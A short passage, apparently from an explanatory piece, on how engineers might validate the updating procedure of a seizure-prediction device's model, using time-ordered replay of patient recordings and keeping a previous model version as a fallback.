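Engineers could instead validate the updating procedure by fixing its rules in advance and running it in time order through long recordings from many patients, much as Williams and colleagues did with hospital visits. This would show how often updates help or harm, but it could not guarantee that the next update for a particular patient will be safe. The device could also keep the previous version of the model and return to it if the new one did worse, though it would take several more seizures to find out.
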